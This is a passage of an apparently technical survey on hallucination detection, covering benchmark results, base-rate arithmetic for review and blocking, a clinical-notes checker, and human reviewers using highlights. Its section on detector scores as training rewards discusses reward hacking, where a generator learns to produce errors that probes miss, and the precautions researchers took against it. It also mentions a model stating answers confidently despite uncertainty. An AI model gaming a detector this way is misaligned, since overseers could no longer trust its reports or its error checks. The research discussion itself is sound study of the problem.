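SHAM-Bench, which Huang and Lane published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of span detectors so far. It has 6,461 examples from six human-annotated datasets, divided into nine test sets and six tasks. Annotators marked 3 percent of the words in RAGTruth's summaries as errors, but 33 percent of those in the Mu-SHROOM answers. Some of the questions and all of the biographies came without a source, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve one for the detectors.

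They tested seven methods. MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whole sentences, and the other five mark spans. Of those five, LettuceDetect and the PsiloQA detector are encoders. The RAGTruth detector is a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to write out the unsupported text, and FAVA is a 7-billion-parameter version trained to mark it. The fifth is prompted GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on. The table gives the average F1 over words for the five span methods.

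| Task | PsiloQA | LettuceDetect | RAGTruth | FAVA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without a source | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.402 |
| Questions with a source | 0.072 | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.696 | 0.603 |
| Descriptions of database records | 0.089 | 0.614 | 0.654 | 0.243 | 0.528 |
| Biographies | 0.363 | 0.198 | 0.354 | 0.244 | 0.525 |
| Summaries | 0.359 | 0.541 | 0.469 | 0.376 | 0.495 |
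| Translations | 0.216 | 0.382 | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| Average of the tasks | 0.239 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.381 | 0.498 |

The RAGTruth detector has the highest average, but two of the six tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth text and a third contains some. Separating the test sets by origin reverses the ranking. These averages are calculated from Huang and Lane's results for each set.

| Method | Three RAGTruth sets | Six other sets |
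|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth detector | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| LettuceDetect, also trained on RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| FAVA | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| PsiloQA detector | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The most dramatic drop is in the RAGTruth detector's score, from 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions to 0.327 on FAVABench, a set of answers to open questions. Much of this drop comes from the difficulty of FAVABench rather than a failure to generalise, because 0.327 is the best score there of any of the five methods. GPT-5-mini scores 0.260, and FAVA, whose developers also created the dataset, scores 0.235. One possible reason for the low scores is that the text GPT-5 retrieved differs from the evidence the annotators used. Mu-SHROOM is better evidence of a failure to generalise, because the RAGTruth detector scores 0.435 there and GPT-5-mini scores 0.642.

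The high scores on RAGTruth are also easy to misread. Huang and Lane calculate F1 for each answer and then average, so an answer with no marked error scores 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. A detector that never flagged a word would get a score equal to the share of answers with no marked error. That share was about 65 percent for the RAGTruth answers in the decision-model study described in the previous section, so on that mix such a detector would score about 0.65, more than GPT-5-mini's 0.56. The RAGTruth detector's score of 0.865 is clearly better, but it doesn't mean that the detector finds 86.5 percent of the errors.

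### Why trained detectors flag too much or too little

Trained detectors tend to flag about as much text as annotators marked in the training data. Huang and Lane compared the share of words that detectors flagged with the share that annotators marked. Annotators marked few words in most of RAGTruth's training summaries. The RAGTruth detector flagged few words in every collection of summaries, including one where annotators marked almost half the text. PsiloQA's training examples mostly contain errors, and its detector flagged too much wherever errors were rare.

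The detectors fail in both ways on the biographies, where 23 percent of the words are marked as errors. The PsiloQA detector flagged far too many words. It found 99 percent of the marked words, but its precision was 0.24, and flagging every word would have given 0.23. The other two missed most of the marked words, with the RAGTruth detector finding 41 percent and LettuceDetect 31 percent.

An idealised calculation shows how the same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose that a certain pattern is three times as common among wrong words as among correct ones. A detector that has learned its training data perfectly multiplies the odds of an error there by three:

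odds of an error = 3 × (share wrong in training ÷ share correct in training)

If 4 percent of a detector's training words were wrong, the odds of an error are 0.125 and the error score is 0.11. If 40 percent were wrong, the odds are 2 and the score is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, only the detector trained on 40 percent wrong words flags the word.

The error rate in training is only part of the explanation. LettuceDetect learned from the same annotations as the RAGTruth detector, yet it found 75 percent of the marked words in the older summaries, compared with 42 percent for the RAGTruth detector. Unfamiliar formats also cause mistakes. AlignScore flagged many correct sentences about restaurants when the source was a structured database record, probably because its training included no such records.

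Huang and Lane recommend training data that includes enough examples of rare errors but keeps the error rate expected in use. For detectors that return scores, changing the threshold might correct some of the over- or under-flagging without retraining. SHAM-Bench can't show how much this would help, because it compares only the final flags.

### What reasoning adds to a prompted model

Letting a prompted model reason before it answers raised the average F1 of all three models that Huang and Lane tested:

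| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.425 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.383 | 0.425 |

Reasoning helped in all but three of the 18 combinations of model and task in Huang and Lane's results, although they write that it helped every model on every task. Qwen3-4B became slightly worse on biographies and translations, and Olmo-3-7B fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on questions with a source. The Olmo comparison uses two separately trained versions of the model, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them.

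Most of Qwen3-4B's improvement came from fewer false alarms. Reasoning raised the share of error-free answers it left unflagged from 13 to 67 percent. GPT-5-mini changed similarly on database descriptions, where its precision rose from 0.27 to 0.51 and its recall only from 0.58 to 0.64. Olmo-3-7B had the opposite problem and rarely flagged anything. On answers with errors, reasoning raised its F1 from 0.28 to 0.39.

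Huang and Lane also had software search for better prompts, using five examples per task. This left GPT-5-mini's average unchanged at 0.497 but lowered its score on Mu-SHROOM from 0.642 to 0.520. Five examples are probably too few to show what annotators in each dataset count as an error.

### Missed errors and mistaken labels

GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that annotators had marked, or 74.9 percent, so an F1 of about 0.5 by word doesn't mean that it misses half of the errors. Many of its flags are in the right place but have different boundaries from the annotators' spans. In one summary that garbles a university's student statistics, it flagged every word that the annotators had marked and twice as many others, which gives an F1 of 0.50 by word but 1 by sentence. Over all six tasks, its F1 was 0.498 by word and 0.691 by sentence.

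But 74.9 percent is a generous count, because one shared word is enough to count as a match. GPT-5-mini's spans had an average of 23 extra words when they were too long and were missing an average of 31 when they were too short. A reader might have to search a long highlight for the mistake.

The other 2,524 spans had no overlapping flag. GPT-5.4 sorted them by the likely reason:

| Reason for the miss | Share |
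|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Claim broader or stronger than the source supports | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Fact attached to the wrong source or subject | 7% |
| Unsupported opinion, such as "cozy" | 3% |

If GPT-5.4's classifications are correct, about 1,615 of the missed spans aren't clear errors, and removing them would raise the share of errors at least partly found from 74.9 to 89 percent. The higher figure is optimistic because no expert checked the classifications, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as the detector, so the two may miss the same mistakes. GPT-5.4 also classified only the missed spans, although some of the spans GPT-5-mini found may be labelling errors too.

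Annotators also leave real errors unmarked. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. They then relabelled RAGTruth's whole test set. A language model's judgements differed from the original labels on 1,546 answers, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original ones.

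Against these fuller labels, LettuceDetect's precision was 73 percent and its recall 29 percent, compared with the 65 and 54 percent its developers reported on the original labels. On the 408 answers, its precision was 91 percent and its recall 13.5 percent. Some flags that had seemed to be false alarms were evidently real errors, and the detector missed many errors that the first annotators had also missed.

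The errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed probably favour trained detectors in SHAM-Bench's results on that dataset. A detector that has learned to miss the same errors scores higher for doing so, while GPT-5-mini scores lower for correctly flagging them. The new labels may instead favour prompted models, because a language model selected the answers that the researchers reviewed.

### Overlap in fourteen languages

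Prompted models did well across Mu-SHROOM's 14 languages. Huang and colleagues' system had the best average rank. It searched the web for each question and asked a model which parts of the answer the search results didn't support. In English, adding the search results raised GPT-4o-mini's IoU from 0.44 to 0.56.

Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used no search. One model marked suspicious spans, three others gave each span a probability of being wrong, and the system kept spans whose average probability was at least 0.7. The researchers tried each of the four models as the marker, and the table shows the best of the four results for each language.

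| Language | GPT-4o with search and an optimised prompt | Four models voting, no search |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Catalan | 0.71 | not reported |
| Farsi | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Finnish | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| English | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| French | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Czech | 0.53 | 0.51 |
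| Chinese | 0.47 | not reported |
| Spanish | 0.40 | not reported |

The English score of 0.61 is slightly above the 0.56 that Belikova and Rykov found for individual annotators. At this level, a higher score may come more from matching the annotators' habits than from detecting errors better. The answers and annotators also differ between languages, so the scores don't show that models understand Italian better than Spanish. Hikal and colleagues suggest that their English score was lower because up to 12 people marked each answer and often disagreed.

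The choice of model can affect accuracy as much as the language does. In Italian, the voting system had an IoU of 0.74 when GPT-4o marked the spans and 0.48 when Qwen-2.5-Max did.

In the 2026 competition on answers about images, the best IoU was 0.48 in English and Italian, 0.52 in French and 0.53 in Chinese. The organisers supplied about 15,200 annotated training examples, and the team that led in French, Italian and Chinese had fine-tuned its models. This fits the pattern that training works well when the test text resembles the training text. But Vázquez and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the ranking. When they repeatedly resampled the test answers, the leading English team's position ranged from 1st to 10th on a measure that also required identifying the type of error correctly. Rankings also changed with how the organisers had chosen the answers, differing most between randomly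 chosen model answers and human-written ones.

### Probes on new question sets

SHAM-Bench includes no probes or other methods that need access to a model's internals, so the evidence on them comes from smaller tests. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes probes on Gemma 3 that were trained on two sets of questions and tested on answers from a third. Both the new kind of probe and a standard linear probe did poorly, and the results were clearly meaningful only when the trivia set was held out. This is probably because the three sets differ in the form of their answers and the kinds of error they contain.

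Some detectors transfer better. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector that measures how a model's hidden states change when its input is altered. After training on trivia questions, it judged answers to reading-comprehension questions with an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.71 to 0.73 for Qwen, without any labels from the new set. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on medical answers they weren't trained on.

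Good results on a dataset that mixes tasks can be misleading. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that errors are much more common in RAGTruth's database descriptions than in its other tasks. A probe could therefore score above chance by recognising the task rather than the errors. Testing the probe on each task separately would reveal this.

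### Trained detector or prompted model?

A trained detector is the better choice for text close to its training data, although gaps in RAGTruth's labels make the size of the detector's lead uncertain. On unfamiliar text, GPT-5-mini with reasoning was more accurate on average. Its F1 also varied less across SHAM-Bench's six tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the RAGTruth detector and 0.21 for LettuceDetect. It led by about 0.09 on the six sets from outside RAGTruth, which is a useful margin, but it is still far from reliable.

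The stability of a prompted model also depends on how a system uses it. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini split answers into claims and check each one, first against sections of the source and then against the whole. This method had a span F1 of 0.40 on the 408 reannotated answers. With one direct prompt to mark the spans, the same model had an F1 of 0.08, though it was nearly as good as the claim-by-claim method at deciding whether an answer contained any error.

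Huang and Lane don't report costs, but an encoder is much cheaper to run than a model that writes out its reasoning for every check. Small open models are a compromise, since a company can run them on its own hardware. One of them, Qwen3-4B with reasoning, averaged 0.442, not far below LettuceDetect's 0.482. A cheaper detector is worth using only if it works on the company's own text, which the company can test with a few hundred labelled answers.

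The comparison may differ for current generators, because about 80 percent of SHAM-Bench comes from older ones. The RAGTruth answers are from models released in 2023 or earlier, and another 38 percent of the benchmark is summaries and translations by still older systems. FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten more recent language models, is probably closer to current use. GPT-5-mini scored 0.387 on it, and the four trained span detectors scored between 0.225 and 0.323.

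## When errors are rare, which flags are worth acting on?

Flags become less trustworthy as the language model makes fewer errors, even if the detector stays the same. Most tests of detectors use text with many errors. In ordinary use, most statements are correct, so false alarms can easily outnumber the errors a detector finds.

### One detector at three error rates

Suppose a detector finds 70 percent of wrong claims and flags 10 percent of correct ones. The best probes from Obeso and colleagues performed about this well on the names, dates and citations in long answers. The table shows what happens when such a detector checks 1,000 claims.

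| Wrong claims | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 140 | 80 | 64% | 7.7% |
| 40 (4%) | 28 | 96 | 23% | 1.4% |
| 10 (1%) | 7 | 99 | 7% | 0.3% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are far fewer errors to find. The same result follows from the odds:

odds that a flagged claim is wrong = (recall ÷ false positive rate) × (share wrong ÷ share correct)

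This detector's recall is 7 times its false positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 7, however common errors are. If errors are very rare, the odds are still low after a flag. For half of the flags to be right when 1 percent of claims are wrong, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 0.7 percent with no loss of recall.

### How often are current models wrong?

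Developers' documents for 2026 models report large improvements, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models released in August, uses a grading model with web access to measure the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of prompts: questions that call for many facts, conversations in which users had reported errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose these prompts because models often fail on them, and warns that the results don't show how common errors are in production.

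OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the same limitation. It reports the share of responses with any error, but only for conversations that users had flagged, where errors are much more common than usual. On these, Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Absolute error rates are available for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. About 0.8 percent of its claims were wrong and 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error, according to Aigazine, a news site summarising OpenAI's system card. The test prompts were meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The next table applies the same 70 percent recall and 10 percent false positive rate to claims and responses. Its last row is hypothetical and assumes that each claim has ten words and each wrong claim has two wrong words.

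| Unit | Share wrong | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 5.8% | 30% |
| Claim | 0.8% | 5% |
| Word | 0.16% | 1% |

A real detector's recall and false positive rate would differ across the three units, so a false positive rate means little unless its unit is stated. For example, if a detector wrongly flagged 10 percent of correct claims, independently of one another, it would flag at least one claim in 88 percent of entirely correct responses with 20 claims.

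When the generator improves, an existing detector's flags are right less often. If a new model cuts the share of claims that are wrong from 4 to 1.6 percent, the share of flags that are right falls from 23 to 10 percent. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, which would lower recall.

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, OpenAI had the model continue earlier ChatGPT conversations and used a judge model to look for misbehaviour. OpenAI considered the predicted increases in misbehaviour fairly low-risk, partly because fabricated facts were very rare and the judge was known to be less precise at identifying them.

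### When is a flag worth checking?

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth checking, because a check may cost much less than a missed error. Let p be the calibrated probability that a claim is wrong, c the cost of checking it, L the cost of leaving an error in place, and r the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong claim fixes it. On average, a check saves p × r × L. It is worthwhile if this exceeds c, which means

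p > c ÷ (r × L)

Suppose checking a flag takes one minute, a missed error adds sixty minutes of later work, and the reviewer fixes 80 percent of the errors they check. Checking a flag then saves time on average if its probability of being an error is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 2 percent.

In the earlier example with 1 percent of claims wrong, only 7 percent of the flags are right, but this is still above the 2 percent needed to break even. Checking all 106 flagged claims takes 106 minutes. The reviewer sees seven errors and fixes 5.6 of them on average, which saves 336 minutes. Checking all 1,000 claims would fix eight errors and save 480 minutes, but it would take 1,000 minutes. With the detector, review saves more time than it takes, even though 93 percent of the flags are false alarms.

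When 20 percent of claims are wrong, even an unflagged claim has a 7.7 percent chance of being wrong. That is above the threshold for checking, so the reviewer should check every claim, whether or not the detector flags it. Flags help the reviewer decide what to check only when the threshold lies between the error rates of unflagged and flagged claims.

The threshold is higher when missed errors do less harm. If a missed error wastes only five minutes, the threshold rises to 25 percent, and the flags aren't worth checking when 4 percent of claims are wrong.

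The rule needs a probability, and a raw error score may be far from one until someone recalibrates it. It also assumes that a check never does harm. Suppose the reviewer mistakenly changes 1 percent of the correct claims, and each of these changes also costs sixty minutes. A check is then worthwhile if

48p − 0.6 × (1 − p) > 1

which raises the threshold from 2.1 to 3.3 percent. The assumed 80 percent chance of a fix also depends on how people respond to flags, which the next section examines.

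### When review time is limited

With 4 percent of claims wrong, the detector flags 124 claims, but a reviewer may have time to check only 50. Checking 50 flagged claims at random would find about 11 errors on average. Starting with the highest error scores should find more, if the scores rank claims within the flagged group better than chance.

When every check and every missed error costs the same, only the order of the scores matters. A detector with a good AUC is then useful even if its probabilities are wrong. When costs differ, the reviewer should rank claims by the expected saving per minute:

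priority = p × r × L ÷ c

The next table uses invented figures for three statements in a medical letter, with r again at 80 percent.

| Statement | Chance of error | Cost of a missed error | Time to check | Saving per minute of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a drug | 3% | 600 minutes | 2 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Date of the last visit | 30% | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 4.8 minutes |
| Spelling of a street name | 60% | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 0.96 minutes |

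The dose comes first although it has the lowest chance of error. A reviewer with three minutes should check the dose and the date. The street name isn't worth checking even with time to spare, because the effort of checking it outweighs the expected harm it would prevent. Sorting the flags by error score alone would reverse this order.

This ranking depends on the values of the probabilities as well as their order. If a detector gave the dose an error score of 0.01 instead of 0.03, the date would move to the top.

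### From logging to blocking

Human review is one of several possible responses to a flag, and each has its own drawbacks. vLLM describes four settings for how HaluGate, the detection pipeline in its software, handles answers in which it finds an error. The last column is an assessment of the consequences of a false alarm.

| Setting | What the software does | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
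| `none` | Logs the flag without telling the user | Very little |
| `header` | Attaches a warning for other software to read and passes the answer on | Depends on that software |
| `body` | Adds a warning to the answer itself | The reader's time and trust |
| `block` | Returns an error message instead of the answer | The whole answer |

For the Eiffel Tower answer, the attached warning lists the spans "1950" and "500 meters", the number of contradictions (two) and the highest severity (4). The receiving application can show a disclaimer, send the answer to a queue for human review, or keep a record for an audit. It can also block only answers that contradict the source and let those with milder problems through with a warning. A separate setting controls what happens when a prompt requires facts but no source is available to check the answer.

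Blocking needs much stronger evidence than a check by a person. If a correct answer is worth V to the user and a wrong one does harm L, blocking is better than showing the answer when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × V, or

p > V ÷ (V + L)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a flag is worth acting on when the probability of error is above 50 percent. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, the threshold is about 9 percent.

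HaluGate's token classifier by itself is a poor basis for automatic blocking. About a third of its flags in the test were false, so the odds that a flag was right were two to one. If the odds of an error in a company's own text were a tenth of those in the test, and the classifier worked equally well, only one flag in six would be right.

An application can also send flagged text back to a language model for rewriting. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. When a probe flagged an entity, the model had to maintain the statement, retract it or correct it. Software identified the most common action across 32 attempts, then chose the attempt with that action that other probes scored highest.

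The flags caught 56 percent of the errors. Of those, the model corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent, and mishandled the other 42 percent. Rewriting therefore corrected or properly retracted only about a third of all errors. A flag doesn't supply the right answer, so a model that got a date wrong the first time may get it wrong again.

### Withholding uncertain answers

Obeso and colleagues tested the effect of withholding answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A probe scored each token as the generator wrote it. If any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the generator and replied that it didn't know. The table shows results per 1,000 questions with a threshold of 0.5, calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of questions attempted.

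| Generator | Correct answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% |

For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 28 to 50 percent, whereas withholding answers at random would have left accuracy unchanged. But the system answered only 19 percent of the questions, down from 76 percent. Obeso and colleagues conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations loses about half of the correct answers, which makes the method impractical for users who expect a helpful system.

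Whether withholding flagged answers is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. With Llama-3.3-70B, the system withheld 116 correct answers and 454 wrong ones, so it did more good than harm if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. Suppose instead that only 5 percent of answers are wrong and the system withholds the same shares of correct and wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would withhold about 41 wrong ones and 520 correct ones. To justify that, a wrong answer would have to do about 13 times as much harm as a correct one does good. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the probe would probably sort answers to easier questions more accurately, but it shows why a result on SimpleQA doesn't justify withholding answers in general.

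A generator can also learn to decline questions without a separate detector, with the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos 5.1 can't look anything up, it declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A model's wording isn't a reliable guide to its uncertainty either. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, stated an answer confidently despite being uncertain of it.

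### A detector for clinical notes

Abridge sells software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation with a patient. The company reports more than 150 partner health systems (*New Innovations, Insights, Reports, and More for Healthcare Executives*, 2025). In August 2025 it published *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, which describes how it checks the drafts. All the performance figures below are the company's own.

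Abridge's guidelines have five categories for how well the transcript supports a statement in a note: direct support, reasonable inference, questionable inference, no mention, and contradiction. If a doctor discusses continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, a mention of diabetes in the note is a reasonable inference even if nobody said the word. A statement that the patient "denies chest pain" is a contradiction if the patient reported having it.

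The guidelines include a separate severity rating for unsupported statements, based on their likely effect on the patient's care. A small mistake in a dose can be severe because it is hard to notice. Severity corresponds to L in the review formula, so a severe error is worth checking at a much lower probability than a trivial one.

The check has three stages:

1. A language model trained on more than 50,000 examples assesses how well the conversation supports each statement and writes out its reasons.
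2. Another automated system reads the flagged statement and the reasons. It then corrects the statement, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm.
3. The clinician reviews the revised draft and edits it if necessary before it enters the patient's record. A feature called Linked Evidence shows the evidence behind the AI-generated text.

In one of Abridge's examples, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects himself to Lexapro. The draft note lists Prozac. The detector's explanation includes the patient's correction, and the system changes the drug in the note. Only searching the transcript for "Prozac" would have missed the mistake.

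On an internal benchmark built from more than 10,000 realistic encounters, Abridge says its system caught 97 percent of unsupported statements and GPT-4o caught 82 percent. GPT-4o therefore missed six times as many (18 percent against 3), but Abridge's system was only about 1.2 times as likely to catch one. These figures don't support the claim in Abridge's announcement that its technology is "6x more likely to find and fix" hallucinations.

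The comparison is also weak evidence about current alternatives, since GPT-4o was already an old model in 2026. Abridge created some of the benchmark's errors by altering statements to make them unsupported, and these may be easier to catch than errors in real drafts.

The largest gap in the account is the missing false positive rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 statements are unsupported and the detector catches 97 percent of them, its published recall. At that recall, about half of its flags are right if it wrongly flags 1 percent of the supported statements, but only 9 percent are right if it wrongly flags 10 percent.

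False alarms matter especially here because the system can change the text before the clinician sees it. If it deletes a correct statement about an allergy, the clinician has nothing in the draft to check, so the mistake is harder to catch than a wrong statement left in. The step that dismisses false alarms should prevent some harmful changes, but Abridge doesn't report how accurate that step is.

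### Detector scores as a training reward

Developers can also use a detector to train the generator, rewarding it for text with low error scores. The generator may then learn to produce errors that the detector misses instead of making fewer errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

A detector can become less reliable even if the generator does not learn to deceive. Suppose a generator makes 100 errors and the detector catches 70 of them. Training then removes 60 of the errors that the detector can catch and none of the others. The generator has improved, because it now makes only 40 errors, but the detector catches only 10 of them, so its recall has fallen from 70 to 25 percent.

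Prasad and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire took several precautions against reward hacking. They used separate probes to flag possible errors and to reward the model's attempts to fix them. The reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own hidden states. The original model also judged whether each attempt was readable and on topic, and the researchers multiplied these ratings by the probe's score.

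Prasad and colleagues estimate that using probes to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same attempts with web search.

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of this came from using the detector while the model wrote. The reduction had three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors without help.
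- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

The 10-point improvement doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims, since the trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original averaged 63.6. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answers better 50.9 percent of the time, so their general quality apparently didn't change much.

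The flagging probes still worked after training. At a threshold of 0.7, their precision was 85 percent and their recall 56 percent when the system inserted corrections as the model wrote, and 88 and 61 percent when it kept corrections separate. It is hard to tell whether training made the probes worse, because the original validation test used a different measure, on which the probe that classifies entities had an AUC of 0.94, and Gemini had already marked the entities. The precision figures come from prompts that invite many specific claims, and precision would be lower on text with fewer errors.

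Prasad and colleagues tested the reward probes by running them on the trained model's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's. The system fixed or retracted almost the same share of errors. This suggests that training hadn't disrupted the internal signals the probes rely on, although the test used only one training run. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a kind of error that Gemini misses could have survived training unnoticed. The researchers say that longer training might eventually teach a model to evade the probes.

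A generator's reward can rise during training even if its first answers improve only a little. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a model that interprets images such as satellite photographs and revises its answers using a detector's feedback. During training, the reward for avoiding hallucinations rose from about 0.14 to above 0.90. On examples chosen to be difficult, the share of first answers with hallucinations fell only from about 90 to 80 percent. The model had mainly become better at repairing answers after the detector flagged them, so it would still need the detector when deployed.

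Training can also improve the detector. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector together with a generator that produces hallucinated answers for it to learn from. Reward hacking could fill the detector's training data with answers that earn a reward but contain no error. The study therefore measures both how many generated answers earn a reward and how many are actually hallucinated.

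## Do highlighted errors help human reviewers?

Highlights can help reviewers fix more errors, but experiments so far have found modest gains and often none. Some displays also lead people to accept wrong answers or check less, which researchers call over-reliance. Few of the experiments used a trained detector. Most showed people the generator's own uncertainty or highlights the researchers made, so they are better evidence of how people react to highlights than of how useful a particular detector is.

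Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things a warning might change: whether people doubt an answer, check it, and rely on it. Someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly.

### Professional translators and four displays

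The most realistic test of a trained detector comes from translation, where people have long corrected machine output for a living. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, worked with 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them did the main task, which was to correct machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, half of them into Italian and half into Dutch. Each editor used one of four displays:

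- No highlights.
- Human-made highlights, which marked text that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- Highlights from XCOMET-XXL, a detector trained on translation errors that people had marked.
- Uncertainty highlights, which marked words whose probability varied most when the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts of its network switched off.

The researchers timed the editors in a warm-up task, then spread fast and slow editors evenly across the displays. They also inserted 13 serious errors into the translations, such as a deleted "no" or a wrong number. Twelve other translators then marked the remaining errors in a sample of 148 segments.

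| Display | Text changed, Italian / Dutch | Major errors left, Italian / Dutch | Inserted errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 5% / 14% | 19 / 24 | 44% |
| Human-made | 12% / 10% | 6 / 32 | 63% |
| Trained detector | 16% / 9% | 28 / 30 | 60% |
| Model uncertainty | 13% / 11% | 42 / 18 | 60% |

Editors fixed 16 to 19 percentage points more of the inserted errors when they had highlights, which is the clearest sign of a benefit. The results for ordinary errors are inconsistent. With human-made highlights, editors left far fewer major errors in Italian but more in Dutch. Across both languages, they left 199 major and minor errors without highlights, 164 with human-made highlights, 203 with uncertainty highlights and 233 with the detector's highlights. Only three editors worked in each condition in each language, so one unusually careful or careless person could account for much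 of the difference, and these totals don't show that the detector made the translations worse.

Italian editors also changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without them, while Dutch editors changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may play a part, but with twelve editors per language, it is hard to separate culture from individual habit.

None of the highlight displays made editing consistently faster. Sarti and colleagues compared editors' work with highlights to the same editors' later work without them. On biomedical texts, two thirds had been slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds had been faster, some by a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues think that a highlighted medical term can lead an editor to search at length for the right word, whereas a clumsy phrase in a post is quick to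 fix. This comparison is rough because the later task included only two biomedical documents. They also write that highlights significantly increased editing speed in Italian, but their statistical model predicts editing time, and its positive coefficients for highlights in Italian suggest slower editing.

### Why human-made highlights helped so little

Sarti and colleagues intended the human-made highlights as an upper limit on what a better detector could achieve. But these highlights recorded edits, and translators also edit for taste. The highlights left out any error that only one of the three earlier translators had corrected. They covered fewer than two thirds of the 13 inserted errors, about the same share as the detector's highlights, while the uncertainty highlights covered all 13.

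The editors also seem to have read the whole text, whichever display they used. Highlights from any two displays overlapped by only 15 to 39 percent, yet the editors' changes agreed by 73 percent on average. Even with human-made highlights, editors changed only 37 percent of the highlighted text in Italian and 26 percent in Dutch.

Most of the editors said the highlights hadn't influenced their work or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Some called the highlights a distraction. Only one of the six who used human-made highlights said they made editing faster and easier. These impressions conflict with the results for inserted errors, so self-reports may underestimate the benefit.

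These figures also change the calculation in the previous section, which assumed that a reviewer fixes 80 percent of the errors they check. Here, editors fixed 60 percent of the inserted errors when uncertainty highlights marked every one, and 44 percent with no highlights at all. For a reviewer who reads the whole text anyway, a flag is worth only the difference. With p and L as before, and c now only the extra time the flag costs, the flag saves time when

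p > c ÷ ((0.60 − 0.44) × L)

If a flag adds one minute of work and a missed error adds sixty, the threshold for flagging is about 10 percent instead of 2 percent. It would be lower for a reviewer who would otherwise read nothing.

### Showing people the generator's own doubt

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people with no medical occupation eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

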